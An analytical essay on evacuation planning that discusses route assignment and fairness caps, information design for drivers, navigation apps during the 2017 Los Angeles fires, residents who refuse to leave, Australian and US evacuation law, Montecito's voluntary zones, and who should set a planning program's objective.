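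Drivers in an evacuation may also do worse than equilibrium. Commuters get close to it by driving the same roads every day, but most evacuees are evacuating for the first time. Kretz, Lehmann and Hofsäß (2018), in *User Equilibrium Route Assignment for Microscopic Pedestrian Simulation*, expect that the user equilibrium will usually be more efficient than the route pattern that emerges by itself in an emergency. If so, part of the possible gain requires no sacrifice from anyone. For example, if all 4,000 drivers took the short road out of habit, they would need 50 minutes, and accurate information about both roads would cut that to 45.

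Officials can sometimes speed up traffic by closing a road. In Braess's paradox, a new link makes every trip longer because it draws all the drivers onto the same congested roads. In Morandi's version, traffic splits evenly between two routes that take 1.5 units of time each, and adding a shortcut that takes no time raises everyone's trip to 2 units. Closing such a link would help without officials having to persuade anybody. But finding one on a real map is computationally hard, and the closed link might be the only way out if the fire cut another road.

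### Sending a few people on a worse road

Kretz and colleagues ask whether it is ethical for planners to use evacuation signs to send a few people on paths that are worse for them so that many others benefit. They suggest the user equilibrium as a benchmark, partly because of this question and partly because they suspect that, in realistic cases, it differs little from routing that makes this trade-off.

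But letting drivers choose also imposes delays on people who never agreed to them, because each driver on the crowded road slows the others. If officials assigned drivers to the two roads in the original example by lottery, every driver's expected trip would fall from 45 to 37.3 minutes, so everyone would have a reason to accept the lottery beforehand. Officials already make one zone wait so that another can use the road, and it is hard to see why they may ask people to wait an hour but never to take a longer route.

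A driver who follows an official route probably assumes that officials chose it for her benefit. She can't easily check, and if the route harms her, it's because she trusted them. Commuters who get the slow road today might get the fast one tomorrow, but few people evacuate often enough for the burden to even out. If officials assign routes by address instead of by lot, residents of the same street may get the slow road every time, which would also be unfair to them as a group.

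The case for the detour is weaker when the longer road is also more dangerous. Suppose every vehicle carries one person, and the long road runs close enough to the fire that 0.6% of those who take it die. The risk on the short road is 0.4% with 3,500 vehicles and 0.1% with 1,750. On average, 17 people die at equilibrium and about 15 at the system optimum. But to reach the optimum, officials have to move 1,750 drivers from a risk of 0.4% to one of 0.6%. On average, 3.5 more of those drivers die, while 5.25 fewer die among the 1,750 who stay on the short road.

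If the long road's risk were above 0.7%, more people would die under the system optimum than under the equilibrium, and the program would still calculate the same improvement in travel time.

A detour of a few minutes seems easy to defend if it is assigned openly and by lot, but sending drivers onto a more dangerous road without telling them does not, even if it reduces total deaths. An agency should therefore set separate limits on delay and on danger, because a route that adds only a few minutes can still pass close to the fire.

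### Limiting how much worse a route may be

A common compromise is to minimise total travel time while capping how much slower an assigned route may be. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in Traffic Routing via Interpolated Traffic Assignment* (2021) calls the result a β-fair system optimum:

$$\min_x \sum_a x_a\, t_a(x_a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad T_P(x) \le \beta\, T_Q(x)$$

where $T_P$ and $T_Q$ are the travel times on any two routes in use between the same start and destination. In the original two-road example, the cap has these effects:

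| Slowest route may take | Vehicles on the short road | Minutes, short road | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No longer than the fastest (user equilibrium) | 3,500 | 45 | 45 |
| 1.2 times the fastest | 2,750 | 37.5 | 39.8 |
| 1.4 times the fastest | 2,214 | 32.1 | 37.9 |
| Any length (system optimum) | 1,750 | 27.5 | 37.3 |

A cap of 1.2 keeps about two thirds of the possible saving, although it moves fewer than half as many vehicles off the short road as the system optimum does. Moving the first vehicles saves the most time because the road is most crowded then.

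The calculation is harder on a real network because travel times depend on the traffic the program is still assigning. Morandi explains that most methods therefore choose the permitted routes in advance, using a stand-in for actual travel time such as distance, travel time on empty roads, or travel time at equilibrium. The delays drivers then experience can exceed the cap.

The choice of stand-in can matter more than the cap. On empty roads, the two routes in the example take 10 and 45 minutes, so a cap of 1.2 would ban the long road. All 4,000 vehicles would then take the short one and need 50 minutes, which is worse than having no plan. At equilibrium both routes take 45 minutes, so a cap based on those times would allow both, and the long road would end up taking 1.64 times as long as the short one. Morandi describes newer formulations that limit the delays drivers actually experience.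 An agency should ask which kind its software uses.

A cap on actual times can still leave some drivers worse off than at equilibrium. In the version where the long road slows down, a cap of 1.2 would leave about 900 vehicles with a 49-minute trip instead of a 45-minute one. Requiring that nobody do worse than at equilibrium would prevent any change in that case.

A cap can also make drivers more likely to follow the plan. Boyles and colleagues describe a model of *bounded rationality* in which drivers accept any route within some margin of the fastest. If drivers in the original example ignored differences of up to 7.5 minutes, the plan with a cap of 1.2 would need no enforcement. But Boyles and colleagues note that the right margin isn't clear even for ordinary traffic, and people who can see smoke may accept a smaller one.

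### Central assignment against evacuees' own preferences

Kim and colleagues measured what central assignment could add in a model that also plans shelters and relief supplies. They used a standard test network based on Sioux Falls, with 24 junctions and 76 one-way links. Evacuees started at 16 junctions, and the other eight were possible shelter sites. The number of evacuees at each starting junction could differ from the forecast by up to 30 percent, with a limit on the total deviation.

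The program chose the shelters and the positions of supply trailers before the number of evacuees was known. One version also assigned the routes, while the other let evacuees choose among acceptable routes, which could be at most 20 percent longer than the shortest route to the same shelter. Both versions minimised the worst-case weighted sum of total evacuation time and unmet demand for supplies.

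Across 18 combinations of shelters, trailers and supply levels, central assignment cut evacuation time by 36 to 79 percent. Its effect on unmet demand ranged from an 11 percent increase to a 91 percent reduction, with increases in five of the six combinations that had only two shelters.

The size of the benefit depended on the objective. In a separate test with four shelters, central assignment reduced evacuation time by only 6 percent when the objective gave that time no weight, but by 62 percent when the weight was 0.01. The central plan with that weight had a 95 percent shorter evacuation time than the central plan without it, and its unmet demand was less than half a percent higher.

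These savings come from comparing a coordinated plan with evacuees who spread out almost at random. The evacuees in the model choose by a formula based on route length that leaves out congestion and barely favours shorter routes. Given a 5-kilometre route and a 6-kilometre one, about 51 percent would take the shorter. Because they do not avoid traffic, the savings do not measure the price of anarchy. Real evacuees might do better than the model's if they could see the queues, or worse if they all headed for one familiar highway.

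Kim and colleagues also assumed that everyone follows an assigned route and that the network has no other traffic. They drew the road lengths and capacities at random. The study is good evidence that coordination can matter a great deal, but a town shouldn't expect the same percentages.

### Telling drivers the truth

At the system optimum in the two-road example, a driver on the long road could save 17.5 minutes by ignoring her instructions. A system could prevent this by hiding the faster road from her. *Information design* is the study of what to reveal and to whom.

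*Information design in Bayesian routing games* (Cianfanelli, Ambrogio and Como, 2023) considers a planner who can see the state of the roads and drivers who can't. Giving every driver the same information, even all of it, does not generally minimise total travel time. The paper therefore studies private recommendations that meet an *obedience constraint*, which means that a driver must not expect to gain by ignoring her recommendation, given what she can infer from it.

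Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that the short road is obstructed and takes at least 90 minutes, and only officials can see whether it is obstructed. If the short road is clear, they send 1,750 drivers down it, chosen at random, and the rest down the long road. If it is obstructed, they send everyone down the long road. A driver told to take the long road can work out that the chance of an obstruction is now 31 percent. She would expect the short road to take at least 47 minutes, so she does best to follow the advice.

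The average trip takes 38.9 minutes under this scheme, compared with 45 if officials published what they knew. Officials say nothing false, and drivers who know the odds have good reason to follow the recommendations they receive. But the scheme works only because officials don't tell drivers when the short road is clear, and a live traffic map would show them.

Such schemes are also hard to extend beyond simple cases. *On Optimality of Private Information in Bayesian Routing Games* (2025) finds that reaching the system optimum requires stronger conditions as the network becomes more general. The example assumes that drivers agree about the odds, but *Robust Information Design with Heterogeneous Beliefs in Bayesian Congestion Games* (2026) studies drivers who don't. *Convergence in a Repeated Non-atomic Routing Game with Partial Signaling* (2022) examines whether drivers will keep following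 advice once they can compare it with their own experience. Evacuees can rarely make that comparison, so they have to trust the agency.

In *Information Design for Regulating Traffic Flows under Uncertain Network State*, Wu and Amin (2019) examine sending some travellers a deliberately noisy signal about one of two roads to limit the traffic that spills onto one route. This may be tolerable for keeping commuters off residential streets, but in a fire, a deliberately unreliable message about which road is passable could kill someone.

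Splitting traffic between two roads requires giving neighbours different advice, which is not dishonest in itself. In *Information Design in Non-atomic Routing Games with Partial Participation* (2020), otherwise similar drivers get different recommendations, and some get none. The practical risk is that two neighbours compare phones and decide that one message must be a mistake. An agency can reduce that risk by explaining before the fire season that it may split traffic, how it will choose who goes where, and how long a detour it may ask for.

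Once that policy is published, an alert doesn't have to list the travel time on every road. But officials should never describe an open road as closed or hide a known danger on the route they recommend. If honest advice doesn't give them enough control, police at a junction can openly direct some cars each way.

### Navigation apps and drivers who ignore the plan

Many drivers will get their route from a phone app instead. These apps normally look for the fastest route for each user, and Morandi cites research suggesting that real-time navigation leaves traffic close to the usual inefficient equilibrium. They can also send people towards the fire. During the Los Angeles fires of December 2017, apps directed drivers into evacuation areas because their data showed no traffic there, according to a city council motion reported by MyNewsLA. Slate's *Can You Trust Navigation Apps During a Major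 Emergency?* (2017) reported that officials at closed roads had to turn these drivers back.

Accounts of the police advice differ. LAist's *LAPD warns navigation apps sent drivers into Skirball Fire zone* (2017) and GeekWire reported that police told drivers not to use the apps, but a police representative told Slate that people near some areas should use them "with caution". Waze worked with the city to mark dangerous road segments as closed. A report in the AI Incident Database puts the number of segments at about 110, and Carrier Management (2017) puts it at about 150. The fires still moved too fast for the app to keep up easily.

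Apps may pick up closures faster today, and an agency can test this by sending the companies a trial closure before the fire season. But even perfect closure data would not make an app follow the official plan. At the system optimum the short road is open and fast, so an app that serves each user separately will send more drivers there. To follow the plan, the company would have to agree to give some customers a slower route and then decide what to tell them.

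Drivers without an app may ignore the plan too. *Learning and Dynamic Route Recommendation Under Unknown Traveler Compliance and Road Conditions* (2026) describes residents who doubt the guidance and fall back on a familiar road, which can recreate the congestion the plan was meant to prevent. In the original two-road example, the plan tells 2,250 drivers to take the long road. If some of them take the short one anyway, and everyone else follows the plan, the results are as follows:

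| Compliance rate among the 2,250 | Vehicles on the short road | Minutes, short road | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,750 | 27.5 | 37.3 |
| 80% | 2,200 | 32 | 37.9 |
| 50% | 2,875 | 38.8 | 40.5 |
| 20% | 3,550 | 45.5 | 45.4 |
| 0% | 4,000 | 50 | 50 |

With 80% compliance, the average hardly changes. But drivers who ignore the plan arrive 13 minutes before those who follow it, which gives everyone a reason to ignore the next plan. The loss would be much larger if the extra cars jammed the short road, an effect this simple formula leaves out.

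A planner can allow for this by recommending the long road to more drivers than need to take it. If officials expected 80% compliance, they could recommend it to about 2,810 drivers, so that roughly 2,250 would take it. If everyone complied, the average would be 38.1 minutes, less than a minute above the optimum. The new route-recommendation model goes further by updating its traffic forecast with drivers' actual choices during the evacuation. Neither method helps with people who refuse to leave.

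Guided routes may also affect who hears the warning. In *The coupled spread of information and potential-driven motion in evacuating agent populations* (2026), Jasperson, Dehay and colleagues simulated 1,000 people who learn of a danger from others nearby. Adding guided routes to the same landscape raised the number who reached the safe area from about 409 to 500. It also left about 48 more people who never heard the warning, probably because those who knew passed fewer people on their way out. The simulation has no roads or official alerts, and the number varied a lot between runs, so the result is only a reason for caution. An agency that directs everyone onto a few corridors should send officers to knock on doors in the streets the traffic no longer passes.

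## Whether people may refuse to leave

When some residents won't leave, a planner has to separate the forecast of how many will stay from the judgement of whether they are entitled to. That judgement depends on their rights and the harm they might do to others. Officials may expect a third of a zone's residents to stay even though the police could legally remove them, or expect everyone to leave a zone where residents have every right to stay.

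If a program confuses the two, it may treat people it expects to stay as if they had already turned down help.

### How a forecast of refusal can come true

Suppose a zone has 600 cars and its road carries 10 cars a minute, so emptying the zone takes an hour if everyone leaves. A program that forecasts that half the residents will stay allows only 30 minutes, so it can order the evacuation half an hour later and give the road to another zone in the meantime. If everyone tries to leave, 300 cars are still inside when the fire arrives. Some residents will see the queue and the smoke and decide they are safer at home, which makes the forecast seem more accurate than it was.

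The same thing can happen with buses. Suppose 300 residents need a seat, the program forecasts that half of them will refuse, and the agency sends buses with 150 seats. If 240 people come to the stops, 150 get on and 90 walk home. The log records that 150 of 300 residents left, as forecast, and a model trained on that log would recommend 150 seats next time. To catch the error, the agency has to record how many people asked for a seat as well as how many got one.

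Planners still need to forecast how many people will refuse to leave. A traffic simulation that ignored refusals would predict queues that never form, and holding seats for people who don't want them could leave others stranded elsewhere. But an agency with enough buses can send enough for everyone and redirect the empty ones once people have had a chance to board. If it doesn't have enough, the commander should at least see how many people the plan would strand if nobody refused.

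Planners can also use a forecast to give a zone more help. TriplePundit (2025) describes a project at Boise State University in which researchers ask residents about their evacuation plans and use the answers in simulations of fire, traffic and behaviour. If many residents would delay because they are unsure what to do, the researchers design a workshop to prepare them.

Designers also have to decide how the objective should count people who refuse to leave. If the program leaves expected refusers out of the number exposed, its score improves with every refusal it predicts. If it counts them like everyone else, it may keep sending officers back to people who have firmly refused. A reasonable compromise is to count everyone as exposed until they turn down a real offer of help, and then report those who refuse separately.

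### What "mandatory" means in law

American officials often call an evacuation order mandatory and an evacuation warning voluntary. Depending on the place, "mandatory" may mean that officers can remove people by force, that staying is an offence, or neither.

In Texas, a mayor or county judge who orders an evacuation may compel people to leave and authorise reasonable force to remove them, under section 418.185 of the Government Code (reproduced by FindLaw). Someone who knowingly ignores a mandatory order and behaves unreasonably may also have to pay for their own rescue.

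In New South Wales, Australia, senior police officers can direct people to leave private premises if there are reasonable grounds to believe that this would protect people from injury or death in an actual or imminent emergency (State Emergency and Rescue Management Act, section 60L, quoted by the legal blog Australian Emergency Law, 2018).

The neighbouring state of Victoria gives people at home much more protection. According to Disaster Legal Help Victoria's *Evacuation orders*, police, fire officers and park rangers cannot order people to leave a property in which they have a financial interest. The exemption covers tenants, farmers who share a crop, owners of goods in a shop, and people who lease a caravan. Anyone without such an interest can face a criminal charge and a fine for refusing to leave.

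Another Victorian law makes the position less certain. Under section 36B of the Emergency Management Act 1986, police in a declared emergency area may authorise someone to stay on their own property, subject to conditions. If police suspect an offence, such as breaking those conditions, they may order the person out and use reasonable force. Australian Emergency Law's *Revisiting evacuations in Melbourne* (2020) argues that a power to authorise someone to stay must include a power to refuse, so police could remove an owner from their home. But it concedes that a court might disagree, and calls the sections "poorly drafted".

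Powers to compel people to leave may make little difference in practice. McAdam (2022), in *Exploring the Legal Basis in Australia for Evacuations from Disasters*, found that every Australian state and territory has evacuation powers, some of which allow force. But according to Australian Emergency Law (2015), officers are unlikely to enforce them, because removing people takes many officers and puts them in danger. A planner therefore shouldn't assume a higher compliance rate just because an order is legally binding.

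### Arguments for and against force

People who stay may later need rescuing, which endangers the crews. That is a serious reason to force them to leave, but removing people also endangers officers and takes time. Suppose two officers need 20 minutes to remove one unwilling man. In that time they could knock on ten doors, and if one household in ten leaves only because of the visit, they would get a household out instead of one person. An agency can also tell residents that crews may be unable to come back, although a crew that hears a child on the phone may go anyway. Charging for rescues, as Texas can, might make people leave earlier, but it might also make them call for help too late.

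An adult's right to take a risk doesn't obviously include a right to impose it on her children. The case for compulsion is strongest for children, though taking a child from a parent during a fire is hard to do safely, and it is much better for the family to leave together. Compelling frail adults calls for more caution, because many can decide for themselves and, as the nursing-home evidence showed, moving them may be more dangerous than leaving them where they are.

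People who change their minds late can block roads that fire crews or other zones need. This justifies strict control of the roads, but not removing someone who really will stay at home. But many people say they will stay and then leave when they see flames.

The main argument against force is that competent adults are entitled to take serious risks with their own lives, and a home or a farm can matter more to them than a planner's objective allows for. A farmer who leaves may lose her animals and her income. Officials can help move the animals, but some of their rules make leaving harder. In Victoria, officers can stop owners from returning, so a farmer who drives her children to safety may not get back to her stock. A pass to return while the road is safe could persuade her to drive them out.

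Residents may also know things that officials don't, such as which track stays passable or which house has survived earlier fires. But experience of ordinary fires can mislead them about an extreme one. Another reason to limit forced removal is that people who expect it may distrust the officers who come to warn them, and hide.

McAdam adds that evacuation is a form of displacement and can last much longer than officials expect. International law lets governments restrict some rights in an emergency, but only temporarily and in proportion to the danger. A government that forces people out therefore takes on more responsibility for where they sleep and when they can return. McAdam finds that Australian law protects evacuees' lives during the emergency but has few provisions for their needs afterwards.

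Force is easiest to justify for children and for adults who can't make the decision themselves, provided that moving them is safer than leaving them where they are. For a competent adult whose decision endangers nobody else, persuasion is usually more respectful than force and a better use of officers' time.

### Australia's "stay or go" policy

Victoria's bushfire policy before 2009 was called "Prepare, Stay and Defend or Leave Early", or "stay or go" for short. Residents could leave well before a fire arrived or stay to defend a prepared house. On 7 February 2009, known as Black Saturday, bushfires in the state killed 173 people.

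The *Final Report* of the Royal Commission that investigated the fires (Teague, McLeod and Pascoe, 2010) concluded that the policy's central tenets "remain sound". Leaving early was the safest option, and defending a well-prepared house was still a reasonable choice in less severe fires. But the policy had not allowed for fires as fierce as those on Black Saturday. Some houses could not be defended, and defending any house took at least two fit and determined adults. So $s$, the risk of dying if you stay and the fire arrives, depends on the fire as well as on the house and the people in it.

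The policy also assumed that residents had a plan. Many instead waited to see what would happen, and left only when a fire was close or someone told them to go. The Commission wanted refuges, shelters and evacuation plans for them. The state government argued that offering more options might discourage people from leaving early. Teague and colleagues replied that the existing two options had already failed people who found neither acceptable. The forecast that many residents would wait should have changed the plan, because officials could keep advising people to leave early while preparing for those who wouldn't.

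The seven policy recommendations in the Victorian Bushfires Royal Commission's *Victoria's bushfire safety policy* include better warnings, assisted evacuation, and lists of vulnerable residents for the local police. None includes a power to force people from their homes. The Country Fire Authority, Victoria's volunteer-based fire service, reported in its *2009 Bushfires Royal Commission final report* that the revised policy put far more emphasis on leaving early. According to the research centre Bushfire CRC (2010), the Commission largely kept the old policy but added that there may be no defendable properties on a day like Black Saturday.

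Some critics thought this was too mild. According to Kissane, Frank Campbell, a farmer and former editor at a wildfire magazine, believed people died because the policy encouraged them to stay and fight a firestorm that nobody could fight. *'Stay or go' policy under fire at royal commission* reports that Joan Davey, whose son, daughter-in-law and two grandchildren died, testified at the Commission's hearings that her son had always intended to evacuate but reconsidered after attending fire authority meetings.

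Her testimony is good evidence that official advice can change a family's decision, but not of how many deaths the policy caused. *Responding to bushfire risk* (O'Neill and Handmer, 2012) reports an analysis of all 172 civilian deaths. To judge how dangerous it was to stay, we would also need to know how many people defended their houses and survived, and how many of those who died would have got out if they had left. Campbell's criticism is most convincing for the worst days, when advice that was reasonable for an ordinary fire could be fatal.

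### Montecito and the word "voluntary"

The Thomas Fire had burned the hills above Montecito, California, a few weeks before heavy rain fell on them in January 2018. Mud and boulders swept through the town and killed 23 people. According to KQED, about 7,000 people lived in the county's mandatory evacuation zone and 23,000 in its voluntary zone.

Erica Goto, Edward Keller and colleagues surveyed and interviewed hundreds of residents. *To Flee or Not to Flee* (Fernandez, 2021) reports that the main reason people gave for staying was that they were in the voluntary evacuation zone. Others felt safe, had never heard of debris flows, had pets, or were tired of evacuating after the fire. Sheriff Bill Brown, quoted in the Press Herald, said people sometimes focused on the word "voluntary" instead of "evacuation".

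The county had also based its evacuation zones on the fire rather than on where mud would flow, so many people in the voluntary zone lived beside stream channels, while many who had been ordered to leave lived outside the danger area. Local knowledge was little help, because a debris flow of this size happens there about once in 1,700 years.

The death counts are weaker evidence about the wording than they seem. Four of the first 21 people confirmed dead lived in the mandatory zone, according to the Los Angeles Times' *At least six people killed in Montecito mudslides were in voluntary evacuation* (2018) and the Santa Barbara Independent's *County Emergency Managers Issued Contradictory Warnings Before Montecito Mudslides*. But the voluntary zone had over three times as many residents. If the other 17 all lived there, the death rates were about 6 per 10,000 residents in the mandatory zone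 and 7 in the voluntary one. These rates still can't isolate the effect of the wording, because the danger varied so much from street to street.

The county's map and written notice also disagreed. The Santa Barbara Independent found that 15 of the 21 had lived in an area that the map showed as voluntary but the notice left out, so some of them may never have known they were in a zone. The survey is therefore better evidence that "voluntary" misled people, although it could only include survivors, who were explaining their decisions afterwards.

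AP's *No more 'voluntary' evacuations in area of California slide* reported in February 2018 that the county had changed its terms to a new scale, running from "pre-evacuation advisory" through "recommended evacuation warning" to "mandatory evacuation order". By December the county had also dropped "mandatory" and redrawn its debris-flow map, according to Bastian (2018). The new map probably matters more than the new terms, because even a clear order doesn't help if it goes to the wrong streets.

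### Who leaves

Compliance changed little after the disaster. The rate was above 60 percent in January and slightly higher in March 2018, when the county told people to leave before another storm, but the increase was not statistically significant. Goto and colleagues suggest that it rose so little because compliance was already fairly high and some residents had lost confidence in the county.

A broader survey drew more than 700 participants from California, Oregon and Colorado. Washington State University's *Researchers work to improve wildfire evacuation planning* reports that most people respond to orders, but that responses vary with education, earlier evacuations, home insurance and whether the household has an evacuation plan. The announcement gives no effect sizes, so a planner can't tell which factor matters most. The survey asked how people might behave in a fire, and their answers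 may differ from what they would do. The researchers compared their models with the 2019 Tick Fire in California. One of them, Ji Yun Lee, concluded that human behaviour "cannot be easily generalized".

Planners should be careful with such predictors. If uninsured households were less likely to leave, a program might order a neighbourhood with many of them to evacuate later, giving poorer residents less time because of a statistical pattern. An agency could use the same pattern to decide where to send officers first.

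### Refusal or inability

After an evacuation order, a map may show only who is still at home, but people can be there for very different reasons. Suppose officers visit 100 of these households and find the following.

| Reason for being at home | Households | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Didn't receive or understand the order | 25 | A visit from someone who speaks their language |
| Have no way to travel | 20 | A suitable vehicle |
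| Are caring for someone who can't travel safely | 10 | An ambulance, or help to shelter |
| Would leave if they could take their animals | 15 | A trailer and a shelter that accepts animals |
| Have decided to stay | 30 | Accurate information and another offer later |

A program that recorded only departures would count 100 refusals, but in this example only 30 households have refused. The animal owners are the hardest to classify. If they would leave once offered a trailer, it makes more sense to treat their case as a missing trailer than as a refusal.

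On Black Saturday, nearly half of the people who died were under 12, over 70, or had an illness or disability. Teague and colleagues class all of them as vulnerable, but some of them may have been able to leave. A healthy 75-year-old, for example, may have chosen to stay. A healthy 40-year-old wouldn't be classed as vulnerable but may have stayed because a parent couldn't be moved. Officers need to ask people why they are staying, which a register can't show.

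### Offers, records and warnings

An agency should keep offering transport after someone refuses. Many people wait to see how a fire develops, so someone who refuses at noon may want to leave by two o'clock. The program should keep the household on its list, schedule another contact, and show the commander the latest time officers could safely go in. The agency should tell residents that time too.

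A record of a refusal should include how many people are in the house, whether they had a real offer of transport, and when someone will ask again. Rescue crews need this information, but people may hide from officers or lie to them if the record could lead to a fine. The agency should therefore promise in advance not to use the record to punish anyone, and delete it once the emergency and any review are over.

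Recording who has left can be simple. During the Victorian fires of December 2015, residents got blue tape to tie to their houses when they left, according to The New Daily's *Leave live Victorian fire residents told* (2015). Officers could then concentrate on houses without tape. Missing tape doesn't prove that someone has refused to leave, or even that anyone is home. Visible tape may also attract burglars.

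Officials in Victoria could not force those residents out, but incident controller Alistair Drayton still told a public meeting that he couldn't afford to lose any of them. A warning can convey urgency without threatening anyone. It should describe what the hazard could do, how likely that is, how long people have to leave and what help they can get. If residents have a legal right to stay, the agency shouldn't hide it, but the message should start with the danger. In Montecito, officials could have given a frightening but accurate warning that boulders could come down the creeks faster than people could run.

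Software can make exaggeration easier. Grist describes a county emergency manager in Alabama who used a chatbot to make a graphic about winds from Hurricane Isaias because he wanted people to focus on the risk. Laura Myers, who directs the Center for Advanced Public Safety at the University of Alabama, said the graphic did what he wanted but "was not meteorologically accurate".

A program that tests several messages and keeps whichever one makes the most people leave would have the same fault, because the objective rewards exaggeration. Suppose a fire has a 10% chance of reaching 1,000 people, and 5% of those who stay would die if it did. An honest message gets 70% of them to leave, while a false claim that the fire is certain to arrive gets 85%. The lie saves 0.75 lives on average. But if the fire doesn't come, and only half the residents believe the next warning and leave, instead of 70%,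 a second threat of the same kind will kill one more person on average. Since the fire fails to come nine times out of ten, the expected loss is 0.9 lives, more than the 0.75 the lie saves.

That result depends on invented figures, and a smaller loss of trust would reverse it. The objection to deception holds whatever the figures are. If the law lets an adult decide whether to stay, officials who lie to her about the danger take that decision away, just as forcing her to leave would.

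Language models can improve warnings without exaggerating. Grist gave Jeannette Sutton, a disaster researcher at the University of Albany, a flood alert from New Mexico that told people to evacuate but didn't say who had sent it or which area had to leave. Sutton used a model, which the company EM1 had trained on her research, to evaluate and revise the alert. The revised version named the county, told people to go to higher ground and warned them not to walk or drive through the water. It included a blank for an official to fill in the missing location.

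## Who sets the objective

Texas law lets a mayor or county judge order people to leave. During a fire, an incident commander may have a minute to approve the evacuation sequence a program recommends. These officials may not have seen the objective the program optimises for. An engineer at the vendor probably chose it, perhaps years earlier, and may have thought of it as a technical setting.

### Where values enter

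A planning system contains at least six choices that affect who faces more danger. Companies publish little about how they make these choices, so the middle column of the table is partly inferred from how they sell their products.

| Choice | Who usually makes it | Who could make it |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | The vendor's engineers | An elected board, on the emergency manager's advice |
| Weights | The vendor, often by leaving them all equal | The same board, after consulting residents |
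| Zone boundaries | Fire, police and emergency-management staff, sometimes with the vendor | The same staff, after residents have checked the map |
| Data on residents | County staff, the census and the vendor's suppliers | County staff, with groups who know who is missing |
| Expected compliance rate | Whoever builds the traffic model | The emergency manager, who could publish a range |
| Default settings | The vendor | The emergency manager, working from a full written list |

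Zone boundaries can conceal how exposed one group of people is, even though they look like plain geography. Suppose officials have promised that no zone will have more than a quarter of its residents exposed. One zone has 1,000 residents, 200 of them in a trailer park, and a plan leaves 150 people exposed, all in the trailer park. The plan passes because only 15 percent of the zone's residents are exposed. If the trailer park were its own zone, 75 percent of its residents would be exposed, and the program would have to reject the plan.

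The Federal Emergency Management Agency's *National Wildfire Evacuation Planning Guidance*, a template for local plans, suggests drawing zones by factors such as population density, vulnerability, fire risk and ways out. An agency may also consider how its public safety services are organised. A boundary that follows a fire district is convenient for the crews, but it could easily put the trailer park and the houses in one zone.

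Default settings matter most when plans tie. In the example of two zones on one road, every order of departure had the same clearance time, but a program that minimised clearance time would still have to pick one. If it evacuated the zones in alphabetical order, zone A would go first and 1,000 vehicles would be exposed instead of 500, although nobody had decided that zone B should bear more of the danger.

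### Who is best placed to choose

| Candidate | Knowledge | Accountability | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| State legislature | Can compare many counties but knows few of their roads | Voters, after public debate | Months or years |
| Elected local board or executive | Knows the area but needs advice on the model | Voters | Weeks for a board, hours for an executive |
| Emergency manager | Knows the plans, the data and the vehicles available | Indirect, through whoever appoints the manager | Days |
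| Incident commander | Has the best view of the fire | Superiors, and reviews afterwards | Minutes |
| Vendor | Knows the model best and the town least | The customer, through a contract | Hours, if the software allows it |
| Affected residents | Know their own needs and streets | Answer to nobody, but live with the result | Weeks or months |

Speed matters a great deal when ordering people to leave, but much less when setting the objective, which an agency can do months before a fire. The commander's main advantage, the ability to decide quickly, therefore doesn't apply to setting the objective. A commander may also come from another county under a mutual-aid agreement and have no standing to decide which local residents should have priority.

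The vendor is the weakest candidate to set the objective, since residents cannot vote it out and usually cannot find out what it chose. Its knowledge of the model is still essential, because someone has to explain how a given objective would affect traffic on local roads.

The emergency manager should probably propose the objective and an elected local board adopt it. The state legislature could set a minimum level of protection for every county. Board members may favour neighbourhoods that vote and donate. An appointed manager has less reason to, but could make a biased choice without anyone noticing. A recorded vote doesn't remove the bias, but it lets the people who lose out see who voted for the objective and contest the decision.

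### Who may order an evacuation

In the United States, which officials can order an evacuation depends on state law. In Florida the governor can direct and compel an evacuation, while section 409.5 of California's Penal Code lets police and sheriff's officers close an area threatened by a disaster.

Because authority varies so much, FEMA's guidance recommends, but does not require, that each plan define who may legally issue a warning or an order. It also recommends that the plan separately name the agencies that will carry out the evacuation, set trigger points (which FEMA calls decision points) for each zone, and make sure that the official who gives the order understands them.

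The template partly addresses the choice of objective. It prompts agencies to set criteria for staggering departures to reduce congestion, and procedures for people at higher risk, but leaves each agency to decide how much less congestion would justify a longer wait for a higher-risk group. Its suggested principles include transparency and accountability in decision-making, and it lists tribal nations, community organisations and the public among the possible users or co-authors of a plan.

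British Columbia, in Canada, has a more uniform system. A 2023 law gives emergency powers to the responsible minister, a provincial administrator, the cabinet and local authorities, according to the Government of British Columbia. A local authority must normally declare a state of local emergency before it orders an evacuation. Under the province's checklist, the order should then identify the issuing authority, the hazard, the declaration, the legal power and the area. If there is no time for that, an incident commander can evacuate people immediately and the local emergency centre then provides support, according to the Regional District of Nanaimo.

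According to Fulton & Company's *New Emergency and Disaster Management Act* (2023), the Canadian law also widens participation in planning by requiring local governments to consult and cooperate with neighbouring Indigenous governing bodies. The bill published by the Legislative Assembly of British Columbia defines "intersectional disadvantage" as the overlapping effects of categories such as Indigenous identity, race, economic status, age and ability. A planner could use that definition as a checklist of groups when comparing who is exposed under each plan.

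These powers concern the order itself. An agency in either country could buy a planning program without anyone deciding who may set its objective.

### Duties not to discriminate

The best-known American case on disaster planning for disabled people began in January 2009, when disability organisations sued the City and County of Los Angeles on behalf of about 800,000 people. Shawna Parks, one of their lawyers, told the Los Angeles Times that advocates had obtained the city's 200-page emergency plan through public records requests and found that it did not consider disabled people's needs (*Los Angeles’ disaster plans discriminate against people with disabilities, judge rules*, 2011).

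In February 2011 Judge Consuelo Marshall ruled that Los Angeles had broken the Americans with Disabilities Act, which covers public services, and Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act, which covers programmes that receive federal money. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Communities Actively Living Independent and Free v. City of Los Angeles* summarises the reasoning. The city offered residents emergency notification, evacuation, transport and shelter, but had no plans to make any of these accessible to disabled people. It argued that it could make ad hoc arrangements in an emergency. The court rejected this because emergency plans are meant to reduce the need for ad hoc decisions.

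That reasoning would create a problem for an agency whose optimiser tends to leave wheelchair users until last. If the agency replied that the commander can always override the optimiser, its argument would be close to the one Los Angeles made and lost. The analogy is untested, because the plan before the court left disabled people out altogether, whereas the optimiser would include them but count them badly.

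A federal court reached a similar conclusion about New York City in 2013. *New Legal Precedent for Inclusive Planning, Preparedness, and Response*, from the National Association of County and City Health Officials, lists the city's failings, including a lack of plans for telling disabled people where to find accessible services in an emergency.

Protection against racial discrimination is weaker when the harm is unintended. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money. Since a 2001 Supreme Court decision, individuals have been able to sue under it only for intentional discrimination. If planning software kept sending buses to a mostly Black district last because the county's register was full of gaps there, residents would struggle to win such a case. Federal agencies can also look at unintended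 effects, but in April 2025 the president ordered them to give that work low priority. State law may go further. The Los Angeles plaintiffs also relied on section 11135 of California's Government Code, which covers race as well as disability in state-funded programmes.

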